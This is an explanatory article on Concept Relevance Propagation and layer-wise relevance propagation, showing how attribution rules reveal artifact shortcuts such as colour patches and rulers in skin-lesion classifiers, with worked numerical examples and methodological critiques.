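# Concept Relevance Propagation and related methods for finding artifact concepts in image classifiers

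## Artifacts, concepts and heatmaps

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) is a method for identifying which learned features an image classifier used to reach a particular decision, and where those features appear in the image. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Researchers use CRP and related methods to look for classifiers that give the right answer for reasons unrelated to the task, a common fault in machine learning.

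Photographs of skin lesions are the usual example. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps an archive of dermoscopic images (magnified close-ups of the skin). According to *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023), the archive is used to train clinicians and support research on automated diagnosis. The 2019 edition sorts lesions into nine diagnostic categories, including melanoma (a dangerous cancer) and nevus (an ordinary mole).

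Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, found large coloured patches next to the lesion in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) explains that the imbalance arose because one group that contributed images was studying nevi in children and put the patches next to healthy lesions. Nauta and colleagues call the patches colour calibration charts, while Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, call them band-aids. Rulers and skin markers appear more often beside malignant lesions.

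A network trained on these images can lower its error by treating a coloured patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Developers usually test a network by measuring its accuracy on images held back from training (Nauta and colleagues held back a random 20%). This won't reveal the shortcut, because a random split puts patches into the test images at about the same rate as into the training images, so the shortcut works equally well on both. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this as a general problem in which accuracy stays high through model selection and evaluation and can then drop sharply in a new environment.

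Nauta and colleagues' classifier correctly classified 75.0% of the benign test images as benign, a rate called specificity. That overall figure combines two very different rates, 99.9% for benign images with a patch and 53.7% for those without one.

The patches probably don't account for the whole gap. When Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over them, specificity on those same images fell only to 78.8%, so the patch images are probably easier cases. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) also suggests this, using AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one. A network trained on all the images scored 0.93 on the full test set and 0.87 on the images without patches. A network trained without any patches scored 0.93 and 0.88. The overall score therefore hides a network's reliance on patches,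 but removing the patch images from the test set exaggerates it.

### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns one number per class. Nauta and colleagues tested VGG16, a standard network with 13 convolutional layers followed by 3 fully connected ones. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it. The network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and, in their version, returns one number for benign and one for malignant.

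A convolutional layer consists of parallel feature detectors called channels, or filters. The network slides each channel's small grid of weights across the layer's input and computes how well the input matches at every position. These values are the channel's activations. Channels learn their patterns during training, which adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors. Some channels end up responding to edges or colours, and others, mostly in later layers, respond to things a person might name, such as fur or the markings on a ruler.

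A concept is a feature that the network has learned to represent, either in one channel or in a combination of several channels, that is, a direction in the layer's activation space.

Write $a_l(x)$ for the activations of layer $l$ on image $x$. The whole classifier is then

$$f(x) = g_l(a_l(x)),$$

where $g_l$ stands for all the layers after $l$. If a ruler in the image affects the output at all, it does so by way of $a_l(x)$, which is why it makes sense to look for artifacts in the middle of the network as well as in the pixels.

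The last layer produces a score $s_c$ for each class $c$, also called a logit. A final step turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The methods in this field mostly explain a class's score rather than its probability, because the probability of "benign" can rise when the score for "malignant" falls, even if its own score stays the same. An attribution method divides the score among parts of the input or network, and the share that a pixel, neuron or channel receives is its relevance. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which CRP builds on, does this by passing the score backwards one layer at a time. A heatmap shows the relevance of every pixel.

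### What counts as an artifact

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans became famous for apparently doing arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to unconscious cues in his trainer's body language. An examiner who checked only the answers while the trainer was present would have had no reason to doubt the horse, because the answers were correct.

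A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that arises from how people assembled the data and may not hold elsewhere. An artifact is a feature that correlates with the label but has no valid bearing on the task. A classifier shows Clever Hans behaviour when it reaches correct predictions by relying on an artifact. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) is among the papers that use the horse's name for this problem. Other researchers study much the same thing as "shortcut learning" or "simplicity bias", and Delzer and Bender complain that these communities mostly cite their own members.

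The phrase "no valid bearing" in that definition can be hard to apply. A scanner's watermark has nothing to do with the patient's condition. A dermatologist's pen mark does have a medical meaning, but Pahde and colleagues still count it as an artifact because the ink has no causal effect on the diagnosis. That seems right, since a classifier that relies on pen marks depends on a judgement a doctor has already made, and the marks will be missing if the classifier is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

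Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether a concept is an artifact. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) lists white streaks on skin lesions as a possible sign of cancer, but white spots and white reflections as spurious. That distinction comes from dermatology and can't be derived from the network's weights. A strategy that a network rarely uses isn't necessarily an artifact either, since it may be a valid response to a rare presentation. A concept can also be an artifact for one class and a legitimate feature for another.

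Anders and colleagues distinguish artifacts from two kinds of deliberate attack. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, to make the network misclassify it. The alteration is tailored to that image and, by their account, has no effect on other images. A backdoor is something the network learns during training. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a grey pixel in a fixed position, to training images from several classes and changes their labels to a target class. The trained network then assigns the target class to any image that contains the trigger.

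Anders and colleagues illustrate the difference between backdoors and artifacts by colouring some white handwritten digits blue. In the artifact version, the blue digits all belong to one class and are correctly labelled. In the backdoor version, the blue digits come from every class except the target, and are falsely labelled as the target. A network can't fit these backdoor images without learning the colour, because nothing else predicts the false label. In the artifact version, the shape of the digit is enough to predict the label, so the network might depend on the blue heavily, slightly or not at all, and nobody can tell which from the data alone. This is also why artifacts tend to have a weaker influence than backdoors and are harder to detect.

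Researchers often insert artifacts on purpose so they know exactly which images contain them. Pahde and colleagues, for instance, add a black circle, like the view through a microscope, to some of the melanoma images. The circle counts as an artifact, not a backdoor, because the labels remain correct.

Only some artifacts occupy a particular region of an image. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) uses annotations for seven types in skin images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. Most of these could be outlined. But a slight shift in brightness between two scanners affects every pixel, which leaves no particular region for a heatmap to highlight or for anyone to mask out. Pahde and colleagues imitate this effect by brightening the chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts.

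Even an artifact with a clear outline can be hard to isolate if it overlaps the part of the image that matters. When a hair crosses a lesion, for example, masking the hair also removes some of the lesion. Artifacts can also be mixed up with valid features inside the network. Pahde and colleagues give the example of colour patterns that indicate a lesion and natural variation in skin tone.

### Where and what

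A heatmap is a local explanation, which means it explains one prediction on one image. It shows which pixels mattered, but not which feature the network detected in them. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates people's ages from their faces. The heatmaps for three faces all highlight the region around the eyes, but the network used different features in each. These were large irises and round eyes for a young child; more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows for an adult in the 25 to 32 group; and heavy wrinkles for someone over 60.

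A heatmap is ambiguous because it adds up the relevance of every feature the network used. If a lesion lights up, the cause could be its irregular border, its colour, the hairs lying across it or some mixture of these. Location is more or less enough to identify a ruler as the cause when it lies in an empty corner of the picture, but not when it touches the lesion.

Global explanations describe the network as a whole rather than a single prediction. One common approach is to collect the images that activate a given channel most strongly. If they all contain rulers, the channel probably encodes rulers. This suggests what the channel detects, but it does not show whether the channel influenced a particular patient's diagnosis.

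Anders and colleagues point out that both kinds of explanation also have a practical weakness when used to search for artifacts. Many global methods measure a network's sensitivity to a feature that the investigator names in advance, so they are of little help with an artifact that nobody suspects. Heatmaps don't require naming a feature, but somebody has to look through thousands of them and notice the pattern. CRP combines the two kinds of explanation by producing a separate heatmap for each chosen channel and pairing it with example images that show what the channel responds to.

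### Encoded, used, harmful

People who say that a classifier "has learned" an artifact can mean that the network encodes the concept, that it uses the concept, or that using it does harm, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

A network *encodes* a concept if one can tell from its activations whether the concept is present in the image. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small linear classifier trained to predict the concept's presence from a layer's activations. A network can encode even a concept that was absent from its training images. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained one VGG-16 network on ISIC images with a microscope lens added to 40% of the melanoma images, and another on images without the lens. They then ran both on a set of images that included the lens. The early layers of both networks encoded the lens because it was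 in the input. It faded out a few layers before the end in the network trained without it, but remained prominent all the way to the score in the other.

Rane and colleagues also found that probes can mislead because their scores depend on the test images. They took the network trained on images without the lens and tested it on a series of image sets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The probe's score for the lens rose too, to as much as 12% of the total over all the concepts they measured, even though the network stayed the same.

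A network uses a concept if the concept contributes to its score. Relevance is one form of evidence, since it estimates how much of the score passes through a given channel. A more direct test is to change only the feature in the image and measure the effect on the output. When Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches in benign images, the predicted probability of cancer rose in 99.7% of them, by 0.27 on average. As a control, they painted over random spots in images without patches and found little change in most cases. The patch therefore contributed to almost all of these predictions, but painting over it changed the classification to malignant in only 21.1% of the images.

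A concept is *harmful* if using it causes wrong decisions on inputs that the classifier can be expected to receive. Neither heatmaps nor an ordinary test set can establish this. In Nauta and colleagues' original images, relying on the patches caused no visible errors, because every patch accompanied a benign lesion. Evidence of harm has to come from cases where the artifact appears without its usual label, such as a malignant lesion with a patch beside it, together with some reason to think that such cases will occur in practice. When Nauta and colleagues made such images by pasting in patches, the share of cancers that the classifier detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Their experiment doesn't measure how often clinics would photograph a melanoma next to a coloured patch, and they say only that there is no guarantee it won't happen.

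## How layer-wise relevance propagation works

When a classifier is linear, its score is a sum, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and can be divided among the inputs by giving each one its own term, $w_i x_i$. The shares add up to the score. A feature that is missing from the image gets a share of zero, however large its weight, and a negative share indicates evidence against the class. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues want explanations of deep networks to keep these properties.

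Each neuron in a deep network computes a sum and then applies a simple function to the result, so the network as a whole is not a single sum. LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, therefore applies the division used for linear models to one neuron at a time, working back from the score to the pixels.

### The basic rule

Suppose neuron $i$ in one layer has activation $a_i$, and the weight $w_{ij}$ connects it to neuron $j$ in the next layer. When the network processes an image (the forward pass), it computes

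$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}, \qquad a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j).$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what $i$ contributes to $j$, and ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

LRP then works in the opposite direction. It sets the relevance of the chosen class equal to that class's score and gives the other classes none. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the share that goes back to neuron $i$ is proportional to what $i$ contributed:

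$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

Neuron $i$ usually feeds several neurons in the next layer, so its own relevance is the sum of what comes back from all of them:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged. The calculation takes about as long as one backward pass through the network, and Samek and colleagues say a graphics processor can produce hundreds of heatmaps per second.

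The fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to 1 over all $i$, so each neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it received. The total is therefore the same in every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = \dots = s_c.$$

This property, called conservation, holds exactly only if the neurons have no biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its sum regardless of the input, and the share of relevance assigned to it never reaches the pixels.

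Conservation is a weak requirement, so a heatmap that sums to the score may still be a poor account of how the network reached it. The flat rule, for example, conserves total relevance but divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, ignoring activations and weights.

### A network with three inputs

A very small network is enough to show how the rule behaves. It has three inputs, the darkness of a lesion ($x_1$), the irregularity of its border ($x_2$) and the presence of a ruler ($x_3$). It has two channels and no biases:

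$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_3 - 0.5x_1).$$

The melanoma score is $h_1 + 2h_2$, where channel $h_1$ responds to the lesion and channel $h_2$ responds to the ruler. A dark lesion weakens the response of $h_2$.

For the input $x = (2, 1, 1)$, the channels take the values $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, and the score is $3 + 2 = 5$. The lesion channel therefore gets a relevance of 3 and the ruler channel gets 2.

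The lesion channel's 3 units divide in proportion to 2 and 1, so darkness gets 2 and irregularity gets 1. In the ruler channel, the ruler contributed 2 and darkness contributed −1, for a sum of 1. The ruler's share is $\frac{2}{1} \times 2 = 4$ and the share of darkness is $\frac{-1}{1} \times 2 = -2$. Adding up what each input received gives

$$R = (0, 1, 4),$$

which sums to 5, as it should.

Darkness gets zero relevance even though it affects both channels, because its +2 through the lesion channel cancels its −2 through the ruler channel. CRP can show these two contributions separately because it follows relevance through one channel at a time. The ruler gets 4, although its channel has a relevance of only 2, because the shares from that channel must add up to 2 and the share for darkness is −2.

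### Gradient times input

The same three numbers come out of a much simpler calculation. The gradient of the score is the list of its slopes, one for each input, and each slope measures how fast the score changes when that input changes slightly. While both channels are active,

$$s = (x_1 + x_2) + 2(2x_3 - 0.5x_1) = x_2 + 4x_3.$$

The slopes are 0, 1 and 4. Multiplying them by the inputs 2, 1 and 1 gives 0, 1 and 4 again.

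This is true of any network built from sums and ReLUs. Suppose that $R_j = a_j \, \partial s / \partial a_j$ for every neuron in some layer, as it is for the score itself. An active neuron has $a_j = z_j$, so the two cancel in the basic rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} \, a_j \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij} \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j} = a_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_i}.$$

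The same relation then holds one layer further down, and so on to the pixels. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on.

The basic rule therefore has the weaknesses of gradients. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) object that multiplying a gradient by an input treats a nonlinear function as linear and leaves unspecified what the input is compared with. They use the function $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raises $F$ from 0 to 1.

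Gradients can also change abruptly. If the lesion in the small network darkens from 2 to 3.9, the ruler channel falls to 0.05 and the score is still 5.0. The basic rule still gives $(0, 1, 4)$, so the ruler appears to account for most of the score, although its channel now contributes only 0.1 to it. At a darkness of 4.1, the ruler channel switches off. The score is then 5.1, but the relevance is $(4.1, 1, 0)$. A barely visible change in the image has moved all of the ruler's relevance to the lesion.

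A real network has many ReLUs that can switch on or off in this way, so its gradient can differ greatly between two images that look the same. This is called the shattered gradients problem, and it makes heatmaps based on the gradient noisy.

### Epsilon, gamma and positive weights

The problem in the last example comes from dividing by a small number. The ruler contributed 2 to the channel and darkness contributed −1.95, for a total of 0.05, so the basic rule multiplied the channel's relevance by $2/0.05 = 40$ for the ruler and by −39 for darkness. Several other rules avoid this problem.

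The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j.$$

Adding $\varepsilon$ to the denominator has little effect when $z_j$ is large. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $\varepsilon$ makes up much of the denominator and absorbs much of the relevance. This makes heatmaps sparser and less noisy but reduces the total relevance.

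Montavon, Binder and colleagues proposed the gamma rule in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019). It gives extra weight to positive contributions. Writing $w^+$ for a weight if it is positive and zero otherwise,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k (w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)} R_j.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is the basic rule. A larger $\gamma$ makes cancellation rarer because the positive terms outgrow the negative ones, and the fractions still add up to 1. In the limit the negative weights drop out altogether, which leaves the positive-weight rule:

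$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+} R_j.$$

If the score and the activations are positive, the positive-weight rule never assigns negative relevance, so relevance can't cancel or blow up, but the heatmap also can't show evidence against the class. This rule is a special case of the alpha-beta rule, which normalizes positive and negative contributions separately, multiplies the positive part by $\alpha$ and the negative part by $\beta$, and subtracts the second from the first. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ removes the negative part.

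For the original input $(2, 1, 1)$, the small network gives the following results. The epsilon row uses $\varepsilon = 1$, and only in the step from the channels to the inputs. This is far larger than usual and makes the loss visible. (*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001.)

| Rule | Darkness | Irregularity | Ruler | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
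| Basic | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 3.25 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.33 | 1 | 2.67 | 5 |
| Positive-weight | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The gamma rule changes only the ruler channel, because the lesion channel has no negative weights. With $\gamma = 1$, the ruler's contribution doubles from 2 to 4, while darkness's contribution stays at −1. The ruler therefore gets $\frac{4}{3} \times 2 = 2.67$ and darkness gets $-\frac{1}{3} \times 2 = -0.67$. Darkness also gets 2 from the lesion channel, for a total of 1.33.

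Every row uses the same network, image and score, but the ruler accounts for 80% of the score under the basic rule, 53% under the gamma rule and 40% under the positive-weight rule, where it ties with darkness. The rule changes how the score is divided but not the total, apart from what epsilon absorbs. A statement such as "the ruler accounts for half of the score" therefore means little without the rule and its settings.

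The gamma rule removes the sudden jump. It assigns the ruler a relevance of 0.2 at a darkness of 3.9 and 0 at a darkness of 4.1.

It would be natural to ask which row is correct, and one way to check is to remove each input and see how far the score falls. Without the ruler the score drops from 5 to 3. Without the irregular border it drops to 4. Without darkness it stays at 5, because the lesion channel loses 2 but the ruler channel doubles and makes up the difference. The drops are 0, 1 and 2, and no row of the table matches them. The basic rule is right about darkness but overstates the ruler by a factor of two. The positive-weight rule is right about the ruler but credits darkness with 2. (The drops also add up to only 3, so no rule that conserves the score could reproduce them.)

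*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a related defect of LRP, which is that some rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the function's output. Darkness in the small network comes close to this. As long as both channels are active, the score is $x_2 + 4x_3$, which doesn't contain $x_1$, but the gamma rule still gives darkness a relevance of 1.33. Whether that is an error depends on the question being asked, because darkness doesn't change the score here but does raise the lesion channel's activation and lower the ruler channel's.

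#### What each rule compares the image with

Samek and colleagues use deep Taylor decomposition to explain theoretically why the rules differ. They treat a neuron's relevance as its activation multiplied by a constant, and explain that relevance by comparing the neuron's inputs with a reference point. Each input's share of the relevance is its difference from the reference point, multiplied by its weight and the constant.

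For the ruler channel, the constant is 2 because the score counts the channel twice. The basic rule uses a reference with no darkness and no ruler, so the ruler's relevance is $2 \times 2 \times (1 - 0) = 4$. With $\gamma = 1$, the reference has a darkness of 1.33 and a ruler value of 0.33, so the ruler's relevance is $2 \times 2 \times (1 - 0.33) = 2.67$. The positive-weight rule leaves darkness at 2 and lowers the ruler value only to 0.5, so the ruler's relevance is 2. The channel's output is zero at all three reference points, but the second and third are closer to the real image.

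This partly answers Cui and Fan's complaint, since LRP does have a point of comparison. But that point is different for each neuron, and the finished heatmap doesn't show it. The argument also assumes that the constant is really constant, which is exactly true at the score but only approximately true in the layers below it.

### Different rules for different layers

Practitioners usually combine the rules. Samek and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers near the output and for the topmost convolutional layers. They recommend the gamma or alpha-beta rule for the lower convolutional layers.

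The upper part of a network is a fairly simple function, so its gradient is informative and epsilon only has to remove some noise. An explanation of the lower layers has to pass through many more ReLUs, and it becomes hard to say whether a single pixel helped or hurt. Favouring positive contributions spreads relevance over groups of neighbouring pixels, which the network probably did use together. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) gives a more practical reason, which is that the lower layers are close to the map people will look at, so the result there has to be smoother. (The sources agree less about the upper layers. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* allows either gamma or epsilon there, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* assigns gamma to them.)

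The first layer needs its own rule because its inputs are pixels, not ReLU outputs. Pixel values may be negative after preprocessing, which the gamma and alpha-beta rules don't allow for. If the software codes black as 0, the basic rule also gives every black pixel zero relevance, even if the network relies on the black tick marks of a ruler. The $z^B$ rule takes the lowest and highest possible pixel values into account, so a black pixel can receive positive relevance where a channel responds to darkness.

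Some other layers need small adjustments. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, so all the relevance can go to that one. After training, batch normalization rescales activations by fixed amounts, and developers usually merge it into the neighbouring layer before running LRP.

There is decent evidence that no single choice of rules suits every network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that mixed rules follow a model's behaviour better than any single rule. But Samek and colleagues used the positive-weight rule throughout the image-processing part of a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes, because it had outperformed a mixture in earlier tests on that network. They add that this rule is not selective enough on a typical image classifier. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found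 that $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ worked well on CaffeNet, while $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* describes this need for tuning as the main drawback of the modified rules. It is a particular problem when looking for artifacts, because someone who adjusts $\gamma$ until the heatmaps look sensible will tend to get ones that outline the lesion, whatever the network is using. Samek and colleagues suggest choosing the settings by an objective measure of quality where one exists.

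### Transformers

Many recent image classifiers are vision transformers, which work differently from convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted average of the others:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is information from token $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to it.

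In a convolutional layer, the weights are fixed after training and only the activations depend on the image. In the product $A_{ij} v_j$, both factors depend on the image, so the basic rule doesn't determine which of them should get the relevance. Gradient times input doesn't solve this because it counts the product twice. For 2 × 3 = 6, it assigns 6 to each factor, for a total of 12.

Researchers had already met this problem in LSTMs, an older type of network for text and other sequences, in which a "gate" multiplies a signal to let it through or block it. Samek and colleagues describe three solutions: give all the relevance to the signal, divide it between the signal and the gate in proportion to their values, or divide it equally. On standard LSTMs, giving everything to the signal worked best. In a transformer, this would mean treating $A_{ij}$ as a fixed weight. The heatmap would then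 show where the information came from but not why the network attended there. A ruler that only redirected attention towards the lesion, and passed on no information of its own, would get no relevance.

AttnLRP, a 2024 extension of LRP, is the usual starting point for transformers. It divides the relevance of each product equally between the two factors, and has separate rules for the layers that rescale the tokens and for the softmax function, which makes the attention weights add up to 1, so that each weight depends on all the others. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, also mention variants that enforce conservation more strictly and one that assigns relevance to a token's position as well as its content.

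Buratti and colleagues think two problems remain. A transformer layer runs several attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel, and most methods treat them as equally important, although some heads attend to a few patches and others to the whole image. Each layer also has a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. If a layer barely changes a token, most of the relevance should go along the skip connection, but existing methods divide relevance between the skip connection and the rest of the layer by a fixed rule.

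GradSkip gives more weight to attention heads that have large gradients and concentrated attention. It divides relevance between the attention path and the skip connection according to the size of activation times gradient on each. In its developers' own tests on ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs) and on images of blood cells, GradSkip had the best scores for faithfulness and needed less than a fourteenth of the computation of the strongest competitor.

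GradSkip also lacks some of the properties that make LRP useful for finding artifacts. It starts from absolute values and rescales them to add up to 1, so its results don't divide the score into parts and can't show evidence against a class. It also assigns relevance only to whole tokens, while a method like CRP would need relevance for the separate features inside them.

### Does the heatmap depend on the network?

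In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps change when the network does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Random weights destroy the network's ability to classify, so a heatmap that stays the same can't show how the trained network reached its decision.

Several methods that alter the backward pass do badly on this test. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reports that they often produce nearly identical pictures after the weights change. ("BP" is backpropagation, the procedure for computing gradients.) The pictures look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, but those outlines are visible in the image regardless of what the network does with it.

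*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt et al., 2019) explains why this happens. Passing relevance back through one layer amounts to multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix. Under the positive-weight rule, that matrix has no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix that gives the same pattern, apart from its overall size, for every starting point.

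Two neurons per layer are enough to see the effect. Suppose that each neuron sends 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one. Start with all the relevance on the left neuron, as one class might, or all on the right, as another class might:

| Layers passed | Starting on the left | Starting on the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
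| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers the two are almost the same. The total relevance is still 1 at every layer, so checking conservation does not reveal the problem. A heatmap made this way still varies from image to image because the fractions depend on the activations. But it contains very little information about what the later layers did with those activations, including how they distinguished melanoma from benign.

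The basic rule avoids this loss of information because its fractions can be negative. If each neuron sends 150% of its relevance straight down and −50% to the other neuron, the total is still 1, but the difference between the two starting points doubles at every layer. This also explains why the basic rule is noisy, since it magnifies small differences whether or not they are meaningful. The positive-weight rule suppresses noise by averaging, which also removes information about the starting point.

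The criticism applies to some of LRP's rules much more than others. It applies fully to the positive-weight rule, which Samek and colleagues suggest as the default for an unfamiliar ReLU network. *When Explanations Lie* finds that the alpha-beta rule is also affected at common settings, even where $\beta$ is not zero. The basic rule is exempt because it equals gradient times input, and the epsilon rule stays close to it when $\varepsilon$ is small. The proof doesn't cover the gamma rule directly, since that rule keeps some negative fractions, but a large $\gamma$ brings it close to the positive-weight rule and presumably to the same problem.

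With the usual mixtures of rules, how much of the difference between classes remains in the relevance depends on the layer. In a VGG16 network with the epsilon rule in the three fully connected layers and the positive-weight rule in the 13 convolutional layers, the difference is still largely intact when relevance reaches the last convolutional layer. Most of the averaging that reduces it happens in the layers below. The relevance of a channel in a late layer should therefore be more reliable than the pixel heatmap computed from it. This matters for CRP, which uses both.

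Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, replied in 2023 that the randomization test is a poor way to rank methods. They showed that heatmaps of pure noise pass it easily, because noise looks different every time. They also pointed out that randomizing a network from the top down leaves the lower layers' activations unchanged. A channel with a very large activation will probably still contribute a lot to the output when the weights above it are random, so even a perfect explanation would change only partly.

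The reply seems right that a heatmap may be wrong even if it changes during the test, and may be better than it looks if it changes only a little. But the reply doesn't refute the proof, which follows from the arithmetic of the positive-weight rule and doesn't depend on randomizing anything. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* suggests reading such heatmaps as showing the input information that the network used, not how much each pixel mattered. On that reading, a highlighted ruler would still be a useful lead, but its brightness would be a poor guide to how much the ruler added to the melanoma score.

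All this assumes that the developer has not trained the network to produce misleading heatmaps, which is possible with almost no change to its predictions.

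## How Concept Relevance Propagation separates learned features

In the three-input network, darkness got zero relevance because its effects through the two channels cancelled. CRP separates such effects by following the relevance of only a few chosen channels at a time.

LRP keeps the chosen class's score at the output and sets every other class's score to zero. Achtibat and colleagues extend this masking to the channels inside the network.

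### The masking step

CRP produces a conditional heatmap in four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and store all the activations.
2. Choose a class and set its relevance equal to its score.
3. Pass the relevance back to some layer $l$, keep it for one or more chosen channels, and set it to zero for every other channel in that layer.
4. Pass the remaining relevance back to the pixels.

As a formula, the masking and the next step backwards are

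$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc} \, R_j(x \mid \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the conditions already set nearer the output, such as the class, and $\theta_l$ is the set of channels chosen in layer $l$. The Kronecker delta $\delta_{jc}$ equals 1 if $j = c$ and 0 otherwise, so the formula keeps the relevance of the chosen channels and sets the relevance of all others to zero. The rest of the formula is the basic LRP rule, and the mask works equally well with the other LRP rules.

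In a convolutional layer, each neuron has a position as well as a channel. The mask selects neurons only by channel, so it keeps relevance at every position where the channel responded. Choosing two channels in the same layer keeps the relevance that passes through either of them, while choosing one channel in each of two layers keeps only the relevance that passes through both.

For the input $(2, 1, 1)$, the lesion channel $h_1$ had a relevance of 3 and the ruler channel $h_2$ had 2. To isolate the ruler channel, CRP sets the 3 to zero and passes back only the 2, which divides as before into 4 for the ruler and −2 for darkness. Doing the same for the lesion channel gives the rest of the explanation:

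| Relevance through | Darkness | Irregularity | Ruler | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lesion channel $h_1$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Ruler channel $h_2$ | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Both (ordinary heatmap) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Darkness counts for melanoma through the lesion channel and against it through the ruler channel. The fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ come from the forward pass and don't depend on how much relevance arrives, so each channel's relevance divides as it would if the other channels had none. The conditional heatmaps for all the channels of one layer therefore add up to the ordinary heatmap, provided that all the relevance passes through that layer. In a network with skip connections, some of it may go around. Adding heatmaps from different layers would count the same relevance more than once, because it passes through one layer after another.

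A channel's total contribution to the score is the sum of its conditional heatmap,

$$R(x \mid \theta) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta),$$

and its contribution from one region $\mathcal{I}$ of the image, such as the corner with the ruler, is the same sum over fewer pixels:

$$R_{\mathcal{I}}(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_i(x \mid \theta).$$

Each channel's total relevance can correct a false impression given by the heatmap. In Achtibat and colleagues' photograph of a dog, the eye stands out in the ordinary heatmap, but the channel for fur contributes more to the score than the channel for eyes. The fur's relevance is spread over a large area, so each pixel gets little of it and looks pale.

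Like LRP, CRP depends on the choice of rule. Under the positive-weight rule, the ruler channel would pass both of its units of relevance to the ruler and none to darkness, so even the conditional heatmap would show no cancellation. The averaging that makes heatmaps for different classes look alike should also affect heatmaps for different channels, and the effect should grow with the number of layers between the channel and the pixels.

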